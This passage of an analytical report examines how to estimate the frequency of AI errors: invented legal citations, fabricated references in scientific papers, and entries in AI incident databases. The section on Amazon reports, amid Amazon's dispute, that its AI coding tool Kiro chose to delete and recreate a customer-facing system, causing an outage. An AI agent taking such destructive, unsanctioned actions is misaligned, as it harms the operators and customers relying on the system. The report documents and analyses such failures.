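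Splitting the lists into federal and state decisions can remove part of this bias. If 600 of the 700 decisions shared by Charlotin and Lexis were federal and 100 were state, separate calculations would give about 808 federal decisions and 734 state ones. The total of 1,542 is well above the 1,344 from the combined lists, because both lists cover federal courts better. But the split doesn't correct for bias within each court system, where both lists will still be more likely to include decisions that attracted attention.

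Lists that specialize in different cases have the opposite effect. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attempt to count citations in mathematics textbooks with two search methods, one by label and one by name. Textbook authors usually need only one of the two, so just 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, which raised the estimated total. The same would happen if Charlotin's contributors looked for decisions that the commercial databases lacked.

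### Bad matches and wrong entries

If two lists contain the same decision but nobody recognizes the match, m is too low and N is too high. Missing 5% of 700 true matches would reduce m to 665 and raise the estimate from 1,344 to 1,414. Berenberg and Bagrow had a harder matching problem because they combined lists of causes and effects that people had described in different words. Court decisions have docket numbers, which should make most matches easy to find if every list records them.

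False matches push the estimate down instead. In January 2026, Charlotin listed two decisions, eight days apart, from the same federal court in California. Both involved someone named Xiong and a lawyer who had cited two invented cases. Someone matching by surname and court could mistake one for the other. Missed matches are probably more common, because lists can shorten long case names in different ways.

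Entries that don't belong on a list usually raise the estimate, because they increase n1 or n2 without increasing m. If a tenth of one list's entries are wrong and match nothing on the other list, the estimate is about 11% too high. If the same is true of both lists, it is about 23% too high.

Charlotin's database has some doubtful entries. In one, a Spanish lawyer cited 19 nonexistent decisions, and Charlotin notes that the court left open whether they came from AI, a badly organized database or plain invention. In another, *Gharavi v. Google*, a federal court in California attributed a nonexistent citation to the lawyer's reliance on Bloomberg Law, a research service. In a third, from Kansas, the judge did not determine whether the brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin's own citation checker found at least two. That entry may well describe a real AI error, but a publisher that flags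 only what judges discuss might have no reason to include it.

Outright mistakes seem to be uncommon. Pfefferkorn explains on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that she started with 117 American entries about lawyers, then removed one duplicate and two entries about people without lawyers. Only the duplicate would distort an estimate of the total. But she was identifying the lawyers and their firms, not checking whether AI had caused each error.

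On balance, an estimate from Charlotin, Lexis and Westlaw would probably undercount the decisions they could include. All three are most likely to include the same well-publicized decisions, which pushes the estimate down, and careful matching can remove many of the errors that push it up.

### What a third list adds

Three lists make it possible to measure some of the dependence between them. The counts below are hypothetical, but they add up to the real total for each list and include the same 700 decisions shared by Charlotin and Lexis.

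| Where a decision appears | Hypothetical count |
|---|---|
| Charlotin only | 278 |
| Lexis only | 129 |
| Westlaw only | 107 |
| Charlotin and Lexis only | 150 |
| Charlotin and Westlaw only | 80 |
| Lexis and Westlaw only | 60 |
| All three | 550 |
| None | Unknown |

Applying the simple formula to each pair of lists gives estimates of 1,344, 1,338 and 1,162. But the three lists together contain 1,354 different decisions, so all three estimates are too low, which means the lists can't be independent.

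Researchers usually handle this with a log-linear model, which treats the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms. The model has one term for the overall level, one for each of the three lists, and one for each pair of lists, which reflects the pair's tendency to include the same decisions. An eighth term, the three-way interaction, covers any pattern among all three lists that the pairs don't explain. There are only seven known counts, so researchers can't estimate all eight terms.

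The usual solution is to set the three-way interaction to zero. The number of missing decisions is then the product of the three single-list counts and the all-three count, divided by the product of the three two-list counts:

(278 × 129 × 107 × 550) / (150 × 80 × 60) ≈ 2,931

This brings N to about 4,285, more than three times any of the two-list estimates. The real lists might give a much smaller number, but the example shows that a two-list estimate can be far too low when the same decisions are likely to appear on both lists.

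Setting the interaction to zero assumes that Charlotin and Lexis are as strongly linked among decisions that Westlaw flags as among those it doesn't. This assumption can't be tested with the data, because any value of the interaction fits the seven known counts equally well. If the true value halved the estimated number of missing decisions, N would be about 2,820, and if it doubled that number, N would be about 7,216. A fourth list would allow the three-way interactions to be estimated, but the model would then need an assumption about the four-way interaction.

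Small errors in matching records matter much more here than with two lists. Suppose 30 of the "Lexis only" decisions were the same as 30 of the "Westlaw only" ones. Correcting this would raise the number shared by only those two lists from 60 to 90 and cut N from 4,285 to about 2,403. A researcher would have to match the records almost perfectly for the result to be useful.

### Limits on dependence instead of independence

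Sun and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to state how strong the dependence could be and accept a range for N. They measure dependence with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a decision is on Charlotin's list if Lexis has flagged it, divided by the odds if Lexis hasn't. An odds ratio of 1 means the lists are independent, and a higher one means they tend to catch the same decisions.

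For two lists, the number of missing decisions is the odds ratio multiplied by the estimate under independence:

missing = odds ratio × (only on list 1 × only on list 2) / on both

If the lists are independent and share 700 decisions, about 97 decisions are missing (358 × 189 / 700). If the odds ratio could be anything from 1 to 10, between 97 and 967 decisions are missing, and N is between 1,344 and 2,214. Sampling error would widen this range a little. When there are limits for several pairs of lists, Sun and colleagues keep only the values of N that satisfy all of them.

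The range is only as reliable as the limits chosen for the odds ratio. The three-list estimate of 4,285 falls far outside this range because it implies an odds ratio of about 31 between Charlotin and Lexis. If the three-list model were correct, a limit of 10 would have excluded the right answer.

The calculation can also start from an assumed total. If 10,000 such decisions existed, the odds ratio would have to be about 91. A link that strong is possible, because a decision that no publisher carries has almost no chance of being on either list.

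### Tests where the true number was known

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a document. They treat each inspector's findings as one catch. According to Takamatsu and colleagues, the first such study, by Eick and others, covered 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects. Briand and others later put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four documents and had professionals inspect them, so the estimates could be compared with the true counts. With too few inspectors, the estimates could be far too low. Court decisions have only two or three comparable lists, which is few by that standard.

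Takamatsu and colleagues ran a much larger test in November 2026, using 1,000 randomly chosen files from the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The compiled proof gave them an almost complete record of which definitions each file used, 88,003 uses in all. They treated this record as one list and the results of a text search as the other.

For definitions from other files, a simple text search found 14,704 possible uses, of which 12,025 were real. The capture-recapture estimate was 1.22 times the true number. A more careful search with fewer false hits reduced the ratio to 1.14. For definitions used within their own file, the estimate was 1.03 times the true number.

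As they acknowledge, these ratios follow directly from the design. When one list contains every real case and no false ones, the estimate equals the true total divided by the share of the other list's entries that are real (apart from Chapman's tiny correction). The test therefore shows how much false entries can inflate the estimate, but not what happens when two incomplete lists depend on each other.

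In the test, even the more careful search missed 40,949 of the 74,660 uses from other files. Some of those uses have no name in the text, so combining several text searches would never reveal them. Similarly, combining lists of court decisions would never reveal false citations that nobody noticed.

Dependence can also make the estimate wrong without any visible sign. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) simulated incomplete logs in which the chance of losing a record depended on its kind. The 95% intervals contained the true number in only 18.7% of trials, and nothing in the output indicated a problem.

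### Lists that would be more independent

The most useful new list would come from software that looked up every citation in a court's filings, because it could include errors that both the opponent and the judge missed. Suppose such a scan of one court found 500 filings with an invented case, and Charlotin's database listed 40 from the same court and period, 25 of which the scan had also found. The estimated total, N, would be 40 × 500 / 25, or 800. The database would then contain about 5% of the court's filings with invented cases.

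The software seems good enough to find most invented cases, but it would also raise many false alarms. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an AI agent built on GPT-5 caught every nonexistent citation and 97% of those that combined one case's name with another's page number. But judging from the overall scores they report, only about half of its flags were correct, even though they put errors in half of the excerpts from legal briefs. In ordinary filings, where errors are rarer, an even smaller share of flags would be correct.

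A person would therefore have to check the results, and limited access to case law would make that harder. Most of the citations that Liu and colleagues couldn't find in the free archive CourtListener used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering, so a scan would need access to those databases. A scan could also mistake human typing errors for AI errors. For example, one brief from before ChatGPT cited page 659 of volume 216 when the case was in volume 276.

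In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest that courts could screen documents at or before filing. A court that kept the results would have a list of citation errors without a separate project. But if it let people correct their citations before filing, the list would include errors in drafts, and fewer of those errors would reach a judge.

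Even a good scan wouldn't be fully independent of the trackers. Software and judges are both more likely to catch a brief with six invented cases than a brief with one, so N would still be somewhat too low. Scanning a random sample of filings from all courts, instead of every filing in one court, would give an estimate for all courts without a second list.

Motions in which one side accuses the other of inventing citations would make another useful list. They would add cases that settled before a ruling and cases in which the judge ignored the accusation. But a motion makes the judge more likely to write about the error, as in the Nebraska divorce appeal *Prososki v. Regan*, so cases on this list would be much more likely than others to appear on Charlotin's. Someone would also need to check the accusations, because the accuser has an interest in making them.

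Complaints to state bars and claims to malpractice insurers could reveal errors that never appeared in a decision. A client might complain after losing a case, or a lawyer might warn an insurer about a mistake that the other side hasn't found. Client complaints would be more independent of the trackers than complaints from judges, which often follow a written decision. Charlotin's entries record several referrals to the bar by judges. Both lists would leave out people without lawyers, who account for about 60% of the American entries, and insurers rarely have a reason to publish their claims.

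Oliver Roberts has proposed that courts report AI-related sanctions to a central administrative office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). These reports could capture state trial court orders that never reach Westlaw or Lexis. They would give a much better count of sanctions, but courts can only report errors that somebody has found.

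## Scientific papers: checking every reference, whether or not AI use is admitted

Looking up every citation in court filings is difficult, partly because so much case law is in paid databases. Scientific papers are easier to check. Millions are free to download, each has a reference list, and public databases hold records of most of the works that scientists cite. A program can therefore look up each reference and count the fabricated ones, even if no author admits to using AI and no reader becomes suspicious.

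Two research groups published such audits in May 2026, each covering about 2.5 million papers. Both found that fabricated references became much more common from mid-2024. But for PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers that both audits covered, one group's estimate of how common they were in the second half of 2025 is about 27 times the other's.

### An audit of 97 million references

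Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, had the idea for the first audit after an AI tool put a false reference in a commentary he was writing. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he knew chatbots invent references and had checked them all, but a journal editor found the false one he had missed. He and four colleagues published their results in The Lancet.

The team examined 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), these papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked only the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number that the biomedical index PubMed gives each paper.

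CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a program that fetched the record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the details in the reference list. When the two didn't match, filters removed likely false alarms, and the program searched for the cited work in PubMed and three other databases. The team recorded a reference error, meaning a real work with the wrong identifier, if any database had the work, and classed the reference as fabricated if none did.

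The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. In 2025 the share was one in 458, and among papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277. Most of the affected papers had only one or two. In the worst example, a 2025 paper on a narrow surgical topic, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated, and all 18 listed real urologists as authors.

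Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the team used AI to separate fabrications from harmless differences such as shortened titles. The system's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it called fabricated were probably real. But the team didn't estimate the system's sensitivity, so nobody knows how many fabricated references it missed.

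### What a tracker of corrections would have found

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when the team ran the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. Topaz gave 林 the same figure and said these papers had been neither corrected nor retracted, so publishers had acted on only about 45 of the 2,810. A tracker built on corrections and retractions would have listed one paper in 55,000, while the audit found fabricated references in one in 880.

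Delay explains some of this gap. If the archive grew at a steady pace, about three-quarters of the affected papers came out in 2025 or later, so journals have had little time to respond to them. But even if all 45 actions concerned papers from 2023 and 2024, publishers would have acted on only about 6% of the affected papers from those years.

In July 2026, the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the aging brain that it had published nine months earlier. According to *谁的锅？* (李想俣 and 梅宝, 2026), the journal's editors had noticed that they couldn't verify some of the references. The commentary's two authors then admitted that they had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references matched nothing in public databases. If Copilot had formatted the list correctly, readers would probably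 never have learned that the authors had used it for this.

### Subtracting the errors that came before AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked references whether or not they carried an identifier. They collected 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint archives, where authors post papers before peer review: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). For recent PubMed Central papers, they used a 10% random sample.

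The group looked up each cited title in an index built from two large databases and matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the remaining 4.9% were websites, news stories or titles the software had misread, and most weren't AI inventions. A language model removed references that didn't look academic, which left 2.33% unmatched, and rereading the titles reduced that to 1.54%. A Google Scholar search then removed more.

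Some real works still had no match, so the group tracked the share of unmatched references over time instead of trying to decide whether any particular reference was fabricated. That share was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022, before many people used AI to write papers, so they treated that level as the method's ordinary error rate and counted only the increase above it.

Cohen-Sasson used the same kind of subtraction to look for AI prose in court complaints. Subtraction works better for references because a program should fail to match most fabricated titles, while nobody knows what share of AI prose his measure detects. For example, suppose the program consistently fails to match 90% of fabricated references and 1% of real ones. If the unmatched share rises by 0.27 percentage points, the fabricated share has risen by 0.30 points.

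Zhao and colleagues estimated these levels for August 2025:

| Archive | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives received 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. These were spread over many papers. The share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the archive, while papers with at least half their references unmatched remained rare outside SSRN.

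### What moderators and journals let through

Counts of fabricated references in published papers leave out those in rejected manuscripts. Zhao and colleagues could estimate these for arXiv because they had 30,981 manuscripts that its moderators had rejected. By August 2025, fabricated references were about 4.5 times as common in rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of all fabricated references passed moderation.

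Those two figures imply that the rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all submitted references but 21% of the fabricated ones. That is a good result for moderators who don't systematically check references. They probably reject many of these manuscripts for other faults that tend to accompany fabricated references.

Journals seem to remove even fewer. The group checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because some unmatched references are real works missing from the databases, which authors have no reason to remove.

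### Why the two audits disagree about PubMed Central

The audits report similar percentages, but in different units. Topaz's team found fabricated references in 0.22% of papers in 2025, or one in 458, while Zhao's group put the rate at 0.27% of references. Papers in Zhao's sample have 51 references on average, so the two figures are far apart once they are in the same unit.

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
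|---|---|---|
| References checked | 97.1 million, all with identifiers | 19.2 million, with or without identifiers |
| Reported rate | 0.22% of papers (2025) | 0.27% of references (August 2025) |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | 51 (last quarter of 2025) | About 1,390 (August 2025) |

Zhao's estimate of fabricated references for August 2025 is twice the number that Topaz's team found in more than three years. A difference in archive size doesn't explain the gap, since both sets of figures imply roughly 60,000 papers a month.

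The main reason is probably that Topaz's team checked only references with identifiers. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier or an invalid one. Other fabricated references were among the 28.5 million references that the team didn't check. Badalova and Mayr (2026) say in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that the team also accepted references with a DOI, the identifier that most journals use. But a nonexistent paper has no DOI of its own either.

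Topaz's team also used a stricter test, counting a reference as fabricated only if its details conflicted with the record for its identifier, it got past several filters, and it was missing from every database the team searched. Zhao's group counted any increase in unmatched titles, so its estimate would have risen if scientists had begun to cite more obscure or very recent works after 2022, even if nobody had fabricated anything.

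If Zhao's estimate is right, Topaz's team caught about one fabricated reference in 27. This is plausible, since it would happen if one fabricated reference in nine carried an identifier and the filters let through a third of those. For Topaz's count to be complete, 26 of every 27 additional unmatched references would have to be real works missing from the databases. That is much harder to believe, because the unmatched share rose in four archives that store their references in different ways. Topaz's figure is best treated as a minimum. Zhao's is probably closer to the truth, though it could be much too high or too low.

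Checking a random 1,000 of the unchecked references from August 2025 by hand could settle much of this. If Zhao's estimate is right and nearly all fabricated references lack identifiers, the sample should include about 12 fabricated ones. If fabrication is as rare among the unchecked references as among those that Topaz's team checked, it should include none or one.

### When the checker creates the errors

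In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter, a researcher at Bakırçay University in Turkey, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about AI could not be traced. He rechecked the data after a reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures, and he withdrew the result in November. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) now puts the rate of fabricated references in the same papers at 0.14%, or 13 out of 9,012.

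His original program read the citations from PDF files, which often lose the spaces between words. When a DOI ran into the web address after it, the program treated both as one identifier, failed to find it and labeled the citation a hallucination. It also counted pieces of tables as references. For the second audit, he used the papers' source files instead of the PDFs and checked 326 doubtful references individually with the help of an AI assistant.

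None of the 939 flagged citations behind the 17% figure was fabricated. The second program automatically confirmed that 652 of them were real works, and another 208 matched no reference. The first program had also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 fabricated references. The correction formula for imperfect checkers couldn't have corrected the 17% estimate, because it needs a checker that flags fabricated references more often than real ones.

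Comparing the results with those for older papers would have exposed the mistake. Text extracted from PDFs was missing spaces before ChatGPT too, so the same program would presumably have flagged a large share of citations in surveys from 2020. Zhao's group also extracted the text of many arXiv papers from PDFs, but such errors cancel out in their estimate as long as the error rate stays the same over time.

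The 95% interval of 0.08% to 0.25% around the new figure of 0.14% is also too narrow, because it treats the references as independent. Eleven of the 13 fabricated references come from two papers, so a different 50 surveys could easily have given a rate several times higher or lower.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) also found that most suspicious references were harmless. They examined 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021 and picked out 464 that might be fabricated. In 225 of these, the title matched a real paper but the authors didn't. The other 239 seemed to cite a computing education venue, but a search for their titles found nothing. After looking for each one by hand, they confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers.

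The 225 came from a list of 828 references with apparently wrong authors. In 229 of those, the reference was correct in the published PDF but garbled in the publisher's database, for instance with "et al." dropped or the surname Chesñevar split in two. Another 150 were committee reports, which people cite in many different ways. Even among the 225, the most common problem was just a missing author.

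The 30 are a minimum, because the researchers followed up only 904 of the 73,968 references they could not match to the publisher's records. Those 904 were the ones that seemed to cite a computing education venue. The researchers did not examine the rest, which made up 64% of all the references, so they would have missed an article that a chatbot had invented and attributed to a psychology journal.

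Their results also suggest that the two large audits missed some fabricated references. Of the 30 fabricated references, 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors. Zhao's group checked only whether titles existed, and Topaz's team counted a reference as fabricated only if it couldn't find the title, so neither would have counted those 17. Such references may be less common elsewhere, since Denny and colleagues specifically searched for real titles with the wrong authors. Checking identifiers doesn't always expose them, because two of the fabricated references that İlter found were distorted versions of real papers with the correct arXiv numbers.

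Ready-made checking tools raise too many false alarms to measure the rate of fabricated references by themselves. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the faulty references. If 3 references in 1,000 are fabricated and RefChecker performs as it did in this test, it will raise about 170 false alarms for every fabricated reference it finds.

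Conferences have nevertheless started to use such tools. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that the machine learning conference ICLR ran an automated checker on its 2026 submissions, rejected papers with confirmed fabrications and reported a significant false positive rate. Checks like this should lower the error rate in published papers, which makes audits of those papers a poorer guide to how often authors submit fabricated references, unless the conferences publish what they catch.

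### People, paper mills and a moving baseline

Readers can't tell from a fabricated reference who or what made it up. Topaz and colleagues give three possible sources: careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. They describe 11 papers from one surgical journal in 2025 that look like a mill's work. The same two people were core authors on all 11, and the papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria.

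Subtracting a baseline rate from before 2023 removes the fabrications that people and paper mills were already producing, if that rate has stayed the same. It seems to have been low. Denny and colleagues searched papers back to 2021 and confirmed no fabricated references from before 2025. Topaz's audit has no period entirely before ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. But biomedical papers usually appear 100 to 200 days after submission, so authors had submitted many of the early 2023 papers before ChatGPT was available.

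Topaz's team found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. Even if AI caused none of the 2023 cases, people fabricating references without AI at the same rate would account for only 7% of the 2026 figure. If that rate had tripled, they would account for 21%. A much larger increase is possible, but it would have had to coincide with the spread of AI writing tools.

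Zhao and colleagues offer more direct evidence that AI is responsible. They estimated AI use from the wording of arXiv abstracts and found that both fields and individual papers with more AI writing had more fabricated references (the correlation across fields was 0.44). This doesn't prove that AI invented the references, since hurried authors may both use AI more and check their sources less. But fabricated references were very rare before AI, so hurry alone is a weak explanation.

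If paper mills have switched to AI, the subtraction correctly counts their fabricated references as AI errors. But the resulting average may then greatly overstate how often honest scientists make these errors.

A bigger risk is that real references have become harder to match. If the share of real references with no match in PubMed Central rose by just 0.1 percentage points after 2022, more than a third of the 0.27% would not be due to fabrication. The stable rate before 2023 doesn't rule out a later rise. The estimate could also be too low if authors now use software that formats references more accurately, because fewer real titles would go unmatched.

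Fabricated references can also become harder to detect as they spread. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao's group accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it. A fabricated reference that other authors copy could therefore be counted as real. The group found that these Google Scholar entries had become much more common since 2024, so this kind of audit may miss more fabricated references each year.

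Changes in who publishes can also raise the rate. Last authors on arXiv papers with unmatched references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than authors on comparable papers, but by 2025 they had largely caught up. Some of the increase may therefore come from inexperienced authors writing more papers, even if nobody has become more careless.

### Errors and successes that these audits can't count

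These audits can't give an error rate for a particular model, because reference lists don't record which model an author used. Fabrication rates vary widely between models. In a 2023 experiment, 55% of the citations ChatGPT produced with GPT-3.5 were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely fabricate citations, though some models still do.

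Fabricated references kept increasing in published papers through 2025 even though models were improving. More scientists may have started asking AI for references, or many may have used older or weaker models. Publication delays also mean that most of the newest papers in Topaz's audit, which ends in February 2026, were probably written in 2025. Neither audit can show whether the models of late 2026 have reversed the trend.

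The audits also can't show how many papers used AI without a fabricated reference. Journal declarations don't help, because only a few percent of AI-assisted papers seem to carry one. But He and Bu estimated from the wording of abstracts that about 17% of papers in early 2025 were AI-assisted. If that share holds for PubMed Central and all the fabricated references came from AI, Topaz's 0.22% of papers implies a surviving error rate of 1.3% among AI-assisted papers. Zhao's smallest increase, 2 percentage points, implies about 12%.

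Even that wide range depends on a doubtful denominator, because nobody has measured how many authors got their references from AI. The same is true of court filings. The 17% also includes papers that used AI only to polish the English.

The largest omission may be real papers cited for claims they don't support. Zhao and colleagues consider this more common than fabrication and much harder to detect. As with the court trackers, the count of invented references could therefore fall while misrepresentation continues.

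Subtracting a baseline would also work much less well for other errors, because people made so many before AI. CIDRAP cites earlier reviews that found errors of some kind in about a quarter of references in medical journals. If AI raised that share from 25% to 26%, researchers would have to check by hand about 15,000 references from before AI and another 15,000 from after it to be reasonably sure the difference wasn't due to chance.

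## AI incident databases: failures that reach the news or a regulator

Researchers can audit reference lists because journals publish them, but most AI-assisted work is a memo, a piece of software or a note in a patient's file, which outsiders rarely see. Two general databases are meant to cover failures in all kinds of AI use, and both rely mostly on journalists to find them.

### Where the entries come from

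The AI Incident Database lists Sullivan & Cromwell's motion as Incident 1558. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), the database's editors work from news reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures. They define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated, so an event can be listed without proof that AI caused the harm.

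*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the editors added 148 incidents from May through July 2026, numbered 1471 to 1618. The highest number suggests that the database holds roughly 1,600 incidents, though the total may differ slightly. Charlotin's tracker of invented citations had 435 court cases from the second quarter of 2026 alone, nearly three times the 148 incidents of all kinds that the editors added in three months.

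The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a much larger list with very little human work. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, one language model then discards AI news that seems irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the majority label. Another model summarizes the event and determines whether it matches an existing entry.

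In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 19,533 entries, about 12 times as many as the AI Incident Database, but that doesn't mean it had found 12 times as many failures. Of the first 17 entries dated December 1, six were hazards, including a former OpenAI researcher's warning that asset prices could collapse and a plan to put a data center in orbit. Two of the other 11 seem to cover the same attacks on Canadian government networks. None of the 17 was about an AI error in a document that someone gave to a client, court or employer.

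The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Dividing incidents by the amount of AI news doesn't give a failure rate. If companies announce twice as many AI products and reporters cover them all, the share falls even though the products fail as often as before.

### One incident or thousands

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The AI Incident Database lists this as one incident, but an editor could just as reasonably have created one entry per family. Paeth and colleagues also point out that nobody knows exactly when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care.

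Chatbots make the problem worse because they can repeat the same mistake with thousands of people. When a failure has the same cause as a known incident, involves the same AI system and does similar harm, the editors treat it as a *variant* of that incident. This makes sense for people who want to prevent failures, but it makes the number of incidents closer to a count of the kinds of failure. Dividing incidents by uses therefore doesn't give a failure rate, because the tenth and the ten-thousandth time a chatbot gives the same false answer would both be variants of one incident.

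Database editors often don't know how many people an incident harmed, or how badly. Companies hold some of that information, but some was never logged and some was deleted. It is even harder to know whether AI caused the harm, because that depends on what would have happened without the system. Paeth and colleagues expect such gaps to remain even if the law requires companies to report incidents.

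One of the database's classification schemes marks each technical cause as known or potential, so researchers can exclude the guesses. In 2024 the scheme covered 188 of the more than 750 incidents in the database.

### Deloitte's invented sources

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a computer system that helps penalize welfare recipients. Deloitte's final report, dated July 4, 2025, cited a book by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford that doesn't exist. According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed because he had never heard of the book and its title was outside Crawford's field.

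Rudge alerted the press. On August 22, a journalist asked the employment department about four doubtful sources, and the department gave Deloitte until the end of the day to respond.

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of September 2, which Australia's Department of Finance later released. The employment department had approved an AI tool for analyzing computer code. After the analysis, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They gave the AI tools a full list of sources, much as Copilot was given a list of identifiers for the retracted PNAS commentary. Staff then reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Nobody has published how many they caught, so the AI tools' error rate can't be calculated even for this one report.

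The letter also claimed that Deloitte had told its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, what caused the errors. In correspondence the department released, a senior official disagreed, writing that Deloitte's staff had apologized for badly transcribed citations but had never told the department that AI was responsible.

The revised report discloses AI use, but Deloitte's covering letter describes only the approved use on computer code. Someone who relied on that description would know that AI had assisted with the report, but not that it had worked on the citations. The public notice from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) describes the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", which gives readers no reason to suspect AI.

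Deloitte repaid A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract. The finance department told a Senate hearing that it learned of the errors in Deloitte's report from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

Rudge could check the report only because the government had published it. If Deloitte had written it for a private company, the few people who read it might not have known Crawford's work, and a company that found the error could have settled the matter privately. Deloitte's size also made the story more newsworthy. The case therefore can't show how often consultants' reports contain invented sources, or whether Deloitte's contain more than smaller firms' reports do.

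### Amazon's outages and the meaning of "user error"

Deloitte eventually accepted that AI had caused its errors, but Amazon disputes that AI caused an interruption at its cloud division, AWS, in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times the interruption lasted 13 hours. Fortune (2026), summarizing the same Financial Times report, says engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes.

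Amazon calls this "user error". It says someone had set up access permissions incorrectly, which could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual change. It adds that the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it.

Both accounts can be true, because the interruption may have required both the wrong permissions and Kiro's choice of what to change. Amazon's argument establishes only that the permissions mattered. An editor would need to know what the engineers would have done without Kiro to tell whether it mattered too, and Amazon hasn't published enough detail for that.

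The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), which software produced from news coverage, notes Amazon's denial but calls the AI tool's actions "central to the events". It reports at least two outages, although Amazon says the second never happened. It also classifies the case as harm to critical infrastructure. Kiro may well have contributed, but that classification is overstated because the affected service displays cloud bills.

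Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. Citing the Financial Times, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but that the reference was deleted before a meeting about the problem. Amazon responded that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

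An editor could count that incident as an AI failure because the agent gave bad advice, as a human error because the engineer followed it, or as a documentation error because the wiki was out of date. The editor could therefore count no AI failures for the whole week, one, or several. The deleted wording doesn't show which count is right, since the first draft may have been wrong. But without leaked documents, the public would probably have heard only that a website had crashed.

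Amazon sells AI coding tools and encourages its own engineers to use them, so it has reason to blame outages on something other than AI. Journalists have the opposite incentive, because an AI agent that breaks a big company's website makes a better story than a permissions mistake. Disputed cases can therefore make the count of AI failures too high or too low.

### Security flaws in AI-written code

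Software projects can contain better evidence of AI use than a consultant's report. Programmers usually save their work as a series of changes called commits, and some AI tools automatically sign the commits they help write. Researchers at Georgia Tech use these signatures to find security flaws that AI introduced.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes software that starts with public advisories, which are notices about known flaws. For each flaw, the software finds the commit that fixed it, works back to the commit that introduced the faulty lines, and looks for an AI tool's signature. The lab then uses a language model to judge whether the signed commit caused the flaw.

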